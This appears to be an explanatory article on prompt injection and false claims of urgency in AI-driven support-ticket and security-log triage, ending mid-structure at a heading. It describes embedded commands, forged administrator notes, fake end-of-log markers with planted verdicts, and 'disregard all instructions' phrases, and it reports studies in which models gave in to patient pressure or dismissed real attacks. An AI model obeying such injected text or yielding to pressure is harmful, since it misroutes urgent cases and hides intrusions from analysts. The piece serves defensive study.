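# Prompt injection in support tickets and automated triage

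## How AI ticket triage works and where untrusted text enters

A support ticket is a written record of a request or a fault, such as a laptop that will not start, a refund that has not arrived, or a login from an unfamiliar country. Most organisations receive more tickets than their staff can deal with at once, so they triage them, sorting them by category and priority to decide who handles each one and how soon. Language models now do a good deal of this sorting. A triage model reads what the sender wrote and returns a category, a priority, and often a summary or a suggested next step. Software projects also sort bug reports this way, and security teams sort alerts.

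AI triage is attractive because support tickets are numerous and expensive to handle. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) writes that a large company's IT service desk receives tens of thousands of tickets a month, and cites an average cost of $17.19 per phone ticket in North America. But the person who writes a ticket has an interest in how it is triaged, which human dispatchers have always had to allow for. A triage model can also mistake part of the ticket for an instruction and follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which text that a model reads makes it depart from the task its operator set.

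### From the web form to the queue

Suppose an employee cannot open a report, though her colleagues can, and she does not need it this week. She fills in the helpdesk's web form with a subject line and a two-sentence description. She could also have sent an email. GitLab's *Sentiment*, a handbook page about the software company's own helpdesk, lists web forms, email and a programming interface among the channels whose tickets are classified automatically in its test environment.

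The helpdesk software then builds a prompt, the text sent to the model. In the complete example in Anthropic's developer guide *Ticket routing*, a fixed template instructs the model to act as a classification system. The ticket comes next, between an opening and a closing tag, followed by the permitted labels and some worked examples. The program inserts the ticket as plain text. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, used a simpler template for customer-support tickets. It contains the subject, the body and a request for one of five priorities, from critical to very low. The answer is limited to 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

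Some systems give the model more information. In *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets*, Lê and Ait Bachir (2025) worked with about 26,000 real tickets and gave their model the title, description, category, department, details of the affected equipment and the time allowed for a solution. They trained a smaller classifier for the task instead of prompting a general model, but one of their preparation steps, converting formatted HTML to plain text, matters for both. Formatting can hide words from a person, for instance with white letters on a white page, and the conversion removes the formatting but keeps the words. A human reviewer who opens the original ticket may therefore see less than the model did.

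The model's output is also text. In Anthropic's example, the model writes its reasoning and then a label, and an ordinary program extracts the label by its tags. The program can route the ticket on the label alone, without anyone reading the reasoning. Gupta asked for a label and a confidence between 0 and 1, so that doubtful tickets could go to a person. The cut-off depends on costs, which Gupta set for illustration at 0 for a correct route, 1 for a human decision and 5 for a wrong route. A wrong route costs most because a person still has to triage the ticket after the wrong team has spent time on it. If the model is right with probability *p*, automatic routing costs 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than the cost of a human decision when *p* exceeds 0.8.

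That calculation needs a trustworthy *p*, and the confidence scores the models reported were not trustworthy. When Gupta's prompt included examples, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reported a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket but got 45.9% of them right. A stronger model with proper definitions of the categories should be more accurate, but its reported confidence would still depend on the ticket text. A ticket written to deceive the model may therefore change the label and raise the confidence score too.

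The operator decides what the software does with the labels. Zendesk's *Intelligent triage use cases and workflows*, a manual page for a commercial helpdesk product, describes rules that send billing questions to the billing team, shorten the reply deadline for tickets with a very negative tone, or answer a common request automatically and set the ticket to Solved. The customer can still write back if the answer didn't address the request. According to Zendesk, the labels come from the ticket's first message, and staff can correct them afterwards.

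At ServiceNow, another vendor, the model does more. FernandoCastro, an employee, described the company's triage workflow for incoming email in a November 2025 forum post. The software checks who the sender is and whether the record is complete, then judges the tone. It passes negative messages to a person and handles neutral or friendly ones automatically, so a sender can avoid a human reader by being polite. For the messages it handles, the model works out whether the customer wants information or an action, copies details such as product names into the fields of the case, sends a reply, and writes a summary of what it did. ServiceNow's software for IT departments changes more of the record. *Agentic AI in Now Assist for ITSM* lists components that choose an incident's category, subcategory and affected item, and then link it to any related major incident. Atlassian's *Triage Assistant*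 writes a summary and a recommended priority straight into the ticket.

People are still involved in most of these systems, but they come in later and read less. Zendesk advertises a saving of 30 to 60 seconds per ticket because nobody has to read the ticket to categorise it. ServiceNow says one of its workflows sorts incidents "without manual review". The human reviewer may first see the employee's problem as one line in a list, already labelled and ranked.

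### Impact, urgency and priority

The rank usually comes from two separate judgements. ServiceNow's *Define priority lookup rules* defines impact as the effect on business processes, and urgency as how long a fix can wait before that effect becomes significant. The two can part company. Atlassian's *How impact and urgency are used to calculate priority* gives the case of a serious incident that will not hurt the business until the end of the financial year, which makes it high in impact and low in urgency. Overall effect is hard to estimate, so helpdesks commonly count users instead; Serena's *Urgency, Impact, and Priority* offers the whole enterprise, a department or a single user as the three levels. With both scores running from 1 (high) to 3 (low), the standard table looks like this:

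| | Impact 1 (enterprise) | Impact 2 (department) | Impact 3 (single user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency 1 (high) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Urgency 2 (medium) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Urgency 3 (low) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Every cell follows from one sum, which Ivanti's *Calculating the priority from the urgency and severity* attributes to ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services (Ivanti writes "severity" for impact):

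priority = impact + urgency − 1

The subtraction only makes the scale start at 1. High impact and high urgency give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which ServiceNow labels critical. Low impact and low urgency give 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, which it labels planning. Firms adjust the table, and Lê and Ait Bachir assign 4 to the low-and-low combination. The employee with the report has a problem that affects only her and can wait, so her ticket is priority 5 under the standard table.

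The number decides the order of work. In a simulation by Ao and colleagues, critical tickets needed a response within 5 minutes and very low ones within 24 hours. No critical ticket met its deadline when the desk took tickets in order of arrival, but practically all did when it took them in order of priority. Ao and colleagues chose the response times that lead to this result, so it illustrates the mechanism rather than measuring a real helpdesk's performance. It also shows that prioritizing helps urgent tickets only while few tickets have high priority.

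In GLPI, an open-source helpdesk program, the user sets a ticket's urgency and a technician usually sets its impact, according to the manual's *Matrix of calculus for priority*. This means that someone other than the sender judges how many people the fault affects. A triage model that reads both scores out of the ticket removes that check, because the sender now supplies the evidence for both. In Lê and Ait Bachir's data, 94.7% of tickets had the same impact label, so nearly all the differences in priority came from urgency, the score that GLPI leaves to the user.

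ServiceNow keeps the priority field read-only by default and computes it from impact and urgency using a fixed rule. The ticket text cannot alter this rule, but if the model picks the wrong impact and urgency, the rule returns the wrong priority without an error.

### Why a model may obey the ticket

A conventional program can keep commands and data separate. When a website looks up a customer's name in a database, a properly written query marks the name as data, so the database never executes it, whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token from a single sequence that contains both the operator's instructions and the sender's complaint, and nothing outside the text enforces a difference between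 them.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, express this in symbols. The operator's instruction is *s*, the ticket is *x* and the correct label is *y*. The program joins the instruction and ticket into a single prompt, *s*‖*x*, where the double bar means that one text follows the other. The model *f* should return *f*(*s*‖*x*) = *y*. An attacker who can write in the ticket turns *x* into *x*′, which contains a second task. The attack works if *f*(*s*‖*x*′) = *y*′, the answer the attacker wanted. The model has to infer from meaning and context which sentences are instructions to follow and which are text to process, and it can make mistakes.

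Training the model and clearly marking the ticket text make attacks less likely to succeed. David C mentions tags like those around the ticket in Anthropic's template as one way to make attacks harder, though a sender can type tags too. In the same post, David C says there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix like the one for databases, and advises operators to plan for attacks that sometimes fool the model.

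The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C links to two early accounts, a September 2022 post by the programmer Simon Willison and one by the security company Preamble about OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2023, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described attacks by someone who never talks to the model directly. One was against Microsoft's Bing Chat. As LLM Armor's *Indirect Prompt Injection* recounts, a user asked an ordinary question, and Bing fetched a web page to answer it. The page contained hidden instructions to send the user's personal information to the attacker.

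In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, while in indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the system processes later. David C's example of the indirect kind is a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV. Tickets are normally indirect too, because the sender never opens a session with the triage model and may not know that one exists. (If a chatbot greets customers first, the same words typed to the chatbot would be direct injection.) The distinction matters mostly because it affects who can notice the attack. Splunk's *What Is Prompt Injection?* points out that direct injection is visible in the chat, while indirect injection is hidden in outside content. With a ticket, the person who could object is the human reviewer, who did not write the text and may have read only the model's summary.

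### Four dishonest versions of one ticket

Suppose the employee decides she wants her report today after all. The honest ticket gets a 5, and she can try to improve on that with four kinds of text.

The crudest method is an embedded instruction. The person filing the ticket describes the fault truthfully, then adds a sentence telling the triage software to return the top priority. This sentence is meant to make the model assign that priority without judging the ticket, and it offers no argument about impact or urgency.

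She can also forge authority by making that sentence look as though someone else wrote it. The ticket might end with what appears to be a note from the service desk manager, or a line of system output, saying that the manager has reviewed the case and set it to critical. A real note like this would be a good reason to raise the priority, and a forged one can look identical in the prompt. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tried both forged notes and bare commands in security logs and found that the forged note often got an attack labelled harmless, while the bare command never did.

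In a false explanation, she writes that the report feeds the company's payroll and that everybody's salary depends on it. The ticket contains no commands and doesn't impersonate anyone. If her claim were true, the impact would be 1, and a careful human dispatcher would assign the same value. The model is doing the task its operator set, but with invented facts. In Choudhary and colleagues' notation, the ticket contains no second task, so on a strict reading this is not prompt injection. The wrong label still does the same damage, though, and a filter that searches tickets for commands won't catch it.

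Exaggerated urgency is surely the oldest of the four, and it takes no knowledge of AI. She describes the fault accurately but exaggerates the pressure, saying that she cannot work at all, needs the file within the hour, and is furious. She is trying to influence the urgency score and, where the software measures it, the tone score. This overlaps with giving a false explanation, since an invented deadline is also a false statement of fact. Roughly, the difference is that the payroll story changes what the ticket is about, while the invented deadline changes how long it can wait.

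The matrix gives some protection against both. If she pushes urgency from 3 to 1 while the impact stays at a single user, the priority only goes from 5 to 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The payroll story alone, with urgency still low, also gives a priority of 3. To reach 1 she has to falsify both scores, which she could do by adding that the payroll runs tonight. If the model names the priority directly, as in Ao and colleagues' prompt, a single misjudgement can take the ticket from the bottom of the scale to the top.

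### What the sender is after

Raising the priority of one's own ticket is the mildest of the three goals, and customers and colleagues probably pursue it more often than criminals do. At Ao and colleagues' simulated desk, every ticket that the model called critical went to a human specialist, so each false alarm took up time that other people in the queue needed for real emergencies. But the specialist will usually discover the trick on opening the ticket and finding only one user and one report, and can then return the ticket to priority 5.

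An attack that downgrades or closes an item somebody should see is worse than one that raises an item's priority, because if it succeeds, nobody looks at the item. The attacker can include an order to mark the item harmless, a forged note that a colleague has already cleared it, or an innocent explanation, written in a calm tone instead of an urgent one. The attacker doesn't have to be the person who filed the item. Security software records the usernames and web addresses that visitors supply, so an alert about an intrusion can contain text the intruder wrote. Pandey and Bhujang list three results that help such an intruder: a harmless label, a summary that omits or plays down the attack, and a recommendation to do nothing. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used a simulated security pipeline that closed an alert after a "benign" verdict with a confidence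 of 0.7 or more, and found that cover stories in attacker-written fields made the model dismiss more real attacks.

Something similar can happen at ordinary helpdesks. If an automatic rule answers routine account questions and sets them to Solved, it can do the same to a report of a stolen account that reads like a routine question. The scoring guide that Ao and colleagues wrote for their automatic judge took points off for ranking a truly urgent ticket too low and added points for a mistake on the cautious side.

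The third goal is to make an agent, a language model that can use software tools, take an action such as editing a record or sending an email. An attacker who can steer an agent can do more than cause a wrong label. Microsoft (2025) says the possible results of indirect injection range from theft of the user's data to unintended actions with the user's credentials. Those credentials matter because the sender of a ticket may have no account, while the agent works with the rights of the employee or service that runs it. David C compares such a system to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges, and says that in the worst case, the attacker could do anything that direct access to the same tools would allow.

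The workflow that FernandoCastro describes already fills in case fields and writes to customers. An agent with broader permissions, reading a ticket about a report that will not open, might also be able to change who has access to the report. An attacker who wants that change does not need a high-priority ticket, and may well prefer a routine one at priority 5 that no person opens until the agent has finished.

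## False claims of urgency

Most people who want faster service will write that the matter is urgent rather than try to take over an agent, and some helpdesk software counts the word itself as evidence. Switch Labs' *Priority Prediction*, a user guide for one such product, lists "ASAP", "immediately" and "urgent" among the signs of an urgent ticket, along with system outages and security breaches. Typical response times are under an hour for urgent tickets and under 24 hours for normal ones, so a word that anyone can type may save the sender most of a day.

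Some operators want their model to react to tone. *TickIt* (2025) describes a language model that escalates support tickets on a cloud platform. Its categories include customer complaints as well as system failures and lost assets, and the managers who look after customers prioritize the most intense complaints. A customer who pretends to be furious is therefore imitating a signal that such a system is designed to detect.

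Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how false urgency affects helpdesk priority labels. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by taking tickets whose true impact and urgency they know, adding an invented deadline or an angry tone to a copy of each, and counting how often the label changes. Human dispatchers would label the same pairs for comparison. Ao and colleagues prompted one of their models to consider urgency, business impact, affected users and risk, but the model had to judge all four from the ticket's subject and body. They measured how well the models classified tickets, but not what happens when the sender lies. The closest experiments come from complaints about banks and, above all, from medicine.

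### Tone and asserted facts

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, took 1,000 consumer complaints about financial companies from a US database. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles imitated writers of different ages, education, social status and location. Three AI systems then chose between no action, an action without payment, and a payment.

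Style made little difference on average. The share of complaints that received a payment differed by less than half a percentage point between, for example, college-educated and high-school styles. But two versions of the same complaint led to different payment decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system, so a customer who files the same complaint twice in different words has a small chance of a better answer.

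Changing the stated facts of a complaint had a much larger effect than changing its style. For 200 of the complaints, Priest had a model add a documented bank error and a financial loss to one copy, and recast the problem as the customer's own mistake in another. The gap between the two copies was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev (a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text) and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. Multiplying every dollar amount by ten raised the two GPT models' rate of awarding payments by 6 to 12 percentage points. The systems had only the text and could not check whether the bank had made an error or how much the customer had lost, so a dishonest customer would gain far more from inventing a loss than from writing like a graduate.

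The same study tested a possible remedy: rewriting every complaint in one plain, neutral style before the decision. This removed 94% of GPT-4o-mini's gap between education levels and 87% of its gap between social classes, while its response to facts stayed at 99% of the original. A helpdesk could do the same to remove shouting from its tickets, but an invented deadline would remain because the rewriting model has to keep every claim at its original strength.

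### Patients who exaggerate

Priest's styles varied in grammar, vocabulary and politeness, but none imitated a frightened customer. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Sense and Sensitivity*, where they used GPT-4o to rewrite 295 medical cases in a more emotional or colloquial tone, and again in a hesitant, anxious one. Five models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three doctors who had read the original case.

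On unaltered cases, GPT-4o got 91.7% of the decisions right, slightly more than individual doctors at 90.5%. The emotional tone lowered its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, never lost more than 3.6 points, but it started with the lowest accuracy.

A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, which might make a different answer right, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority view had stayed the same. The doctors' accuracy changed by less than a point, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. These averages also cover rewrites that changed or removed the patient's gender. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and the rewrites often made this worse. But the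 pattern varied between models, so an emotional message doesn't reliably lead a model to recommend more care.

A good triage nurse allows for exaggeration. If the nurse knows that a patient describes every headache as the worst pain ever, the phrase counts for less. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested whether language models can do the same. In their set-up, the urgency *y* depends on the patient's condition and not on the patient's way of talking, *f*. The model sees only the messages, *x*, which reflect both. The rational estimate considers each possible way of talking and weights it by how likely it is:

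p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*f* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *f*), summed over every *f*

Suppose a patient's messages indicate a 90% chance of an emergency if the patient is accurate, but only 20% if the patient exaggerates. If the model assigns an 80% probability to this patient exaggerating, the chance of an emergency is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

The dataset holds 1,390 cases with four urgency labels: emergency, urgent, observation and routine. Samanta and colleagues ran 100 of them, spread evenly over the labels. They split each case into five to eight symptom details, and a language model playing the patient revealed one detail per message. It played each case as four kinds of patient: one who is accurate, one who exaggerates the symptoms and resists reassurance, one who downplays them, and one who has settled on a self-diagnosis. They tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families,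 with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The larger models were good at recognising the type of patient. By the middle of the conversation, the best gave the correct type a probability of about 0.80. But their errors in judging urgency stayed roughly the same as more messages arrived. When Samanta and colleagues added the model's own guess about the patient to the question, several of the mid-sized and large models made smaller errors. These models could often tell that a patient was exaggerating, but didn't use this properly until their guess was included in the prompt.

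Even when the patient reported accurately, the models also mislabelled between 54% and 95% of the urgent cases, often by raising them to emergency. A sender with a moderately pressing problem may therefore reach the top label without exaggerating. Five of the seven models gave the correct label a lower probability after chatting with an accurate patient than after reading the same facts as plain statements. The two largest showed no clear difference.

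### The weight of the opening complaint

A ticket usually starts with a subject line, and a visit to an emergency department starts with the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how much the chief complaint affects a model's urgency rating. Six models read conversations between a nurse and a patient, 425 of them written by language models and 50 by clinicians. Each model rated the patient's urgency after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and again at four later points. The ratings used the Emergency Severity Index, a standard scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

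The score measures agreement with the correct labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large errors more than small ones. Models given the complete hospital record scored between 0.592 and 0.701. When working from the conversation, they scored lower at every point, and giving them more of it did not significantly improve their scores.

Srirag and colleagues deleted parts of the conversation to find out which ones mattered. Removing the chief complaint changed the score by 0.02 to 0.21, and the effect lasted to the end of the conversation. Removing later turns made almost no difference. The models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked, so they hadn't missed that evidence. But for the four open models, the probability *p* of the correct label fell as the conversation went on. The average of −ln *p* rose by 0.74 to 1.82,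 which corresponds to a fall in *p* by a factor of about two to six.

In another test, the models could wait for more information before committing to a label. Three clinicians who did the same task on 50 conversations tended to wait longer, and all scored at least 0.887. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215. The models are from 2026, so their age doesn't explain the gap. In the main experiment, extended reasoning improved only one small model, and at most slightly.

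If triage models treat tickets the same way, an alarming subject line could outweigh a body that mentions one user and no deadline. This is a guess, because the complaints in this experiment were honest. The complaint's position also seems to matter less than its content. When Srirag and colleagues moved the chief complaint to the end of the conversation, the final scores returned to normal, so a sender might do just as well by putting the alarming sentence last.

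### Pressure for a particular result

Some senders keep pushing, as did the simulated patients in *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They demanded opioids for a recent back strain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a low-risk headache, all of which medical guidelines advise against. The model playing the doctor had the relevant guideline in its instructions. The patient, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept up the demand for ten exchanges using one of five tactics. Testing 19 models on three conditions and five tactics, with five runs of each combination, gave 1,425 encounters. Three models, including the Gemini model that played the patient, judged by majority vote whether the doctor gave in. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of two physicians on a sample of 95 encounters.

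| Tactic | Share of encounters in which the model gave in |
|---|---|
| Citing supposed studies | 39.3% |
| Expressing fear of a catastrophe | 36.1% |
| Appealing to what friends or other doctors did | 35.8% |
| Persisting and challenging the doctor's judgement | 35.4% |
| Treating the request as already settled | 35.1% |

The differences between tactics were small enough to be due to chance, and the choice of model mattered much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never complied, Mistral Medium 3.1 always did, and newer models were not consistently more resistant than older ones. An operator who wants a triage model that resists pressure would learn more from testing several models than from listing the phrases customers use.

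Models also gave in more often to demands for a scan (44.0%) than to demands for opioids (27.2%). GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52% of those for scans. Peng and colleagues suggest that the harm from opioids is vivid and immediate, while the harm from an unnecessary scan is slow and spread out. Giving one ticket a higher priority resembles the scan, since the harm falls on other people in the queue whom the model never sees. However, the experiment tested requests for treatment and did not measure urgency labels. Most tickets also get their first label from a single message, without ten rounds of argument.

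An attacker can do better still by revising the text after each answer. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), Pan, Jian and colleagues had automated attackers do this, and cues designed to trigger cognitive biases changed the recommendation in 81% of tests.

For the customer service benchmark in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages from customers seeking refunds, discounts, private data and other things they were not entitled to. There are ten messages for each of ten domains: an airline, a hotel front desk, a bank, a car dealer, an electronics retailer, an online shop, a healthcare portal, a housing site, a second-hand marketplace and a games store. Five models each wrote one reply to every message, and two judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a success for the customer.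 Some of these successes are only promises, because a 4 includes replies that agree to the request but state that the model lacks the access to carry it out.

The messages use five kinds of attack. Payload splitting, which breaks a request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them together, succeeded most often, at 26.2%. Adding meaningless text or a trigger such as a link came next, at 19.3%. Role play, which includes posing as a manager, and obfuscation, which hides the request in a code or odd spelling, each succeeded 12.3% of the time. Attempts to cancel the model's instructions came last, at 10.2%. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support, 28% in the hotel domain, and between 2% and 6% in housing, healthcare and the second-hand marketplace. Each domain had only ten messages, so that ranking may depend heavily on the particular messages used. DeepSeek v3.2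 was the easiest model to exploit (26.5%) and Claude Opus 4.1 the hardest (6.5%).

None of the five kinds is plain exaggeration. The closest is blunt insistence that the customer is always right, which Zhang placed in the least successful group. This is only mildly reassuring for a helpdesk, because Zhang's customers wanted things that company policy forbids, which gave the models a reason to refuse. A triage model has no rule against assigning top priority. It is supposed to do so for tickets that warrant it, and a false claim of urgency makes a ticket look like one of them.

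The effects found in the medical experiments probably also occur at helpdesks, but their sizes probably differ. At a helpdesk, as in these simulations, the model reads an account from someone with a stake in the outcome and picks a label from an ordered scale. Neither failing to discount exaggeration nor relying on the main complaint is specific to medicine. However, a model that answers patients has good reason to be cautious, because a missed emergency can kill, whereas a helpdesk can instruct its model to keep the top priority rare. Fear is also weak evidence of illness, while anger is not evidence of a broken server. Many of the tested models were small or already old when the results came out. Where a fixed rule computes priority from impact and urgency, exaggerating urgency alone may not produce the top priority.

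### When claims are cheap

Suppose a helpdesk receives 1,000 tickets, of which 50 are urgent, and all 50 senders say so. If 10% of the other 950 senders also claim urgency, the desk gets 95 false claims and 145 claims in total, so 50/145, or 34%, are true. If 40% of them do it, there are 380 false claims, and only 50/430, or 12%, are true. In general, if a share *b* of tickets is urgent and a share *q* of the other senders claims urgency anyway,

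share of claims that are true = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*q*)

Since only 5% of tickets are urgent, false claims outnumber the true ones even at a modest rate. A specialist who checks the claims in random order opens about three tickets for each urgent one in the first case, and nearly nine in the second. If every ticket claims urgency, only 5% of the claims are true, and they don't help the specialist find the urgent tickets.

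A claim of urgency is what economists call cheap talk, because making it takes no effort and nobody can easily check it. When 10% of the non-urgent senders claim urgency, one more false claim lowers the share of claims that are true by about a quarter of a percentage point, which nobody will notice. It also moves the sender ahead of more than 850 people who made no claim, who now wait longer and have more reason to exaggerate next time. A human dispatcher may remember who made a false claim last month, but a triage model that reads one ticket at a time has no record of it unless the software adds the sender's history to the prompt.

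### The cost of ignoring true claims

Even in the worse of the two cases, senders' claims of urgency are useful. All 50 urgent tickets are among the 430 that claim urgency, so the desk can safely leave the other 570 for later. If the desk told the model to disregard the claims, the 50 could be anywhere in the 1,000, and it would miss people who had told the truth. In real queues, some people also play down serious problems, as one group of patients in *BayesBench* did, and a desk that relied on claims alone would miss them.

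Treating every claim of urgency as true is worthwhile if the harm from missing the true ones exceeds the effort wasted on the false ones. With 95 false claims and 50 true ones, a missed urgent ticket must do at least 95/50 = 1.9 times as much harm as a false alarm. With 380 false claims and the same 50 true ones, it must do at least 7.6 times as much. A stolen account or a failed payroll run would probably meet that threshold, but a slow printer would not.

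Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-BENCH*, measured both mistakes in medical triage, where undertriage means giving a case too little urgency and overtriage means giving it too much. They rebuilt 500 cases from real consultations and patient questions, and split the information in each into up to three steps. At each step, the right response is to ask for more information, suggest self-care or monitoring, recommend ordinary medical care, or recommend urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 steps and gave the models a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

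The table applies four of the models' error rates to the imaginary queue of 50 urgent and 950 other tickets. It illustrates the trade-off and doesn't predict how these models would handle IT tickets. The rates of missed urgent cases are based on only 51 examples.

| Model | Urgent tickets missed, of 50 | Other tickets labelled urgent, of 950 | Share of urgent labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
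| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 157 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 79 | 35% |
| Gemini Pro | 19 | 57 | 35% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 28 | 5 | 82% |

HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, would give the specialists a short list of mostly urgent tickets, but would leave more than half of the urgent tickets in the ordinary queue. GPT-5.5 would miss only five urgent tickets, but would send 157 non-urgent ones to the front. Anyone who judged the desk by complaints about false alarms would prefer HuatuoGPT-o1, because missed tickets don't produce such complaints. However, a model can sometimes miss fewer urgent tickets without its urgent labels becoming less reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro would be right equally often when they marked a ticket urgent, but Claude Opus 4.7 would miss 12 fewer urgent tickets.

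A system can also underestimate many urgent cases while overestimating many minor ones. Hua and colleagues cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, undertriaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and overtriaged 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Making such a system more sceptical of claims would reduce overtriage but probably increase undertriage.

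When a ticket claims urgency without giving details, it often makes sense to request them, such as how many people cannot work and when the deadline is. In the cases where Hua and colleagues considered a request for more information the correct response, the 11 models gave one only 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often, they recommended ordinary medical care instead. A helpdesk could have its software request the details automatically, and a specific answer is also easier to check against the company's records than the word "urgent".

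## Instructions hidden in security logs

Security teams work through a queue of alerts, much as a helpdesk works through tickets. Their software collects logs, which are automatic records of logins, web requests and other events, and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Analysts have to find the real attacks among the false alarms, and some teams now use a language model to label the alerts, summarise the events or recommend a response. An intruder wants the alert about their attack to move down the queue or disappear, and can write some of the text it contains.

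### How an intruder gets to write in the log

Suppose somebody attacks an online shop with an SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a login form in the hope that the database will run them. The shop's server logs the time, the visitor's network address and its own response. It also logs what the visitor sent, including the page address, the username, the form's contents and the user agent, a line in which a browser normally gives its name and version. The server doesn't check that line, so the attacker's program can put a sentence there instead, and the server will store it beside the evidence of the attack.

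Pandey and Bhujang point out that delivering instructions through logs takes the attacker no extra effort. Somebody who hides instructions on a web page must wait for a victim's model to open it, but a server logs attacks automatically, so one request can carry both the attack and text that presents it as harmless. They assume that the attacker has no account with the defender and cannot change a log entry after it is written. The attacker knows that a language model somewhere reads the logs, but does not know its prompt.

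The security company Tenable (2025) demonstrated the problem in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises logs for Google Cloud customers. Its researchers put instructions in the user agent of a web request. When a customer asked the assistant about the log, it followed the instructions, which the customer could see only by opening the full log entry. Google has since fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

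### Four kinds of injected text

To measure how often such text works, Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 recording attacks and 80 recording harmless traffic. The attacks included SQL injections, logins with stolen passwords and attempts to smuggle data out through domain-name lookups. In each attack entry, they put injected text in one field, chosen at random from those an outsider can write in. They then had GPT-4o-mini read each of the 200 entries.

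There were four kinds of text. The first was a plain command to disregard all instructions and call the entry harmless. The second, a disguised command, had the same content but began with a prefix that made it look like encoded data. The third, forged authority, was a note supposedly from a security administrator who had approved the entry. The fourth imitated the formatting of the prompt, with a fake end-of-log marker followed by a fake final verdict, so that the verdict seemed to come from the software and not from the visitor. This is also forged authority in a sense, but its results were different enough to keep it separate.

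Four kinds of text, three tasks and four levels of defence make 48 conditions. With no defence, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Injected text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Disguised command | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated formatting | 17% | 96% | 39% |

Plain commands never got an attack labelled harmless, with or without defences. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because developers have trained models to resist such well-known phrases. The forged note worked on 82 of the 120 attacks. Such a note is believable because security teams do exempt some alarming traffic, such as that of a firm they have hired to test their defences.

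Pandey and Bhujang did not run the same attacks without injected text, so the table lacks a true baseline. The disguised commands are a fair substitute. They failed every time, so the model could evidently recognise these attacks when the added text did not mislead it, although the odd text itself may have made the model more likely to do so.

### Why summaries are easier to corrupt than labels

Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counted more kinds of failure for summaries. An attack on a label succeeded only if the model chose "benign". An attack on a summary succeeded if the summary followed the injected text, left out the attack, or ended by calling the activity harmless when the log contradicted that. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation.

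The model has to make only one choice to label the attack on the shop, and the database commands in the login form point strongly to one answer. A summary requires it to decide which facts matter, which to omit and how firmly to state the conclusion, and injected text can affect each of those decisions. If the summary mentioned some failed logins from one address but omitted the database commands, it would contain no false statement, but anyone relying on it would miss the attack.

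A simple check on the output may not help either. Pandey and Bhujang found no explicit "benign" label in any of the undefended summaries with imitated formatting, even though 96% of those summaries were corrupted. Software that only looked for that label would have missed nearly all of the corrupted summaries. The count may be slightly off, because the one corrupted summary they print says that the entry has been classified as benign. The log in that case contained an obvious SQL injection, which the model described as routine traffic.

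Imitated formatting was much more effective against summaries than against labels. Pandey and Bhujang say the model often treated the fake end marker as part of the text's structure. If the model treats the log as having ended with a verdict, it may well build its summary around that verdict, but it still has to assess the entry to choose a label.

Recommendations were harder to corrupt than summaries, but a corrupted recommendation may do more direct harm because it is advice to take no action on a real attack. Analysts who doubt a label can check the log entry beside it, but they usually read summaries to avoid reading the entries, and a recommendation to do nothing gives them even less reason to look.

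### What the defences achieved

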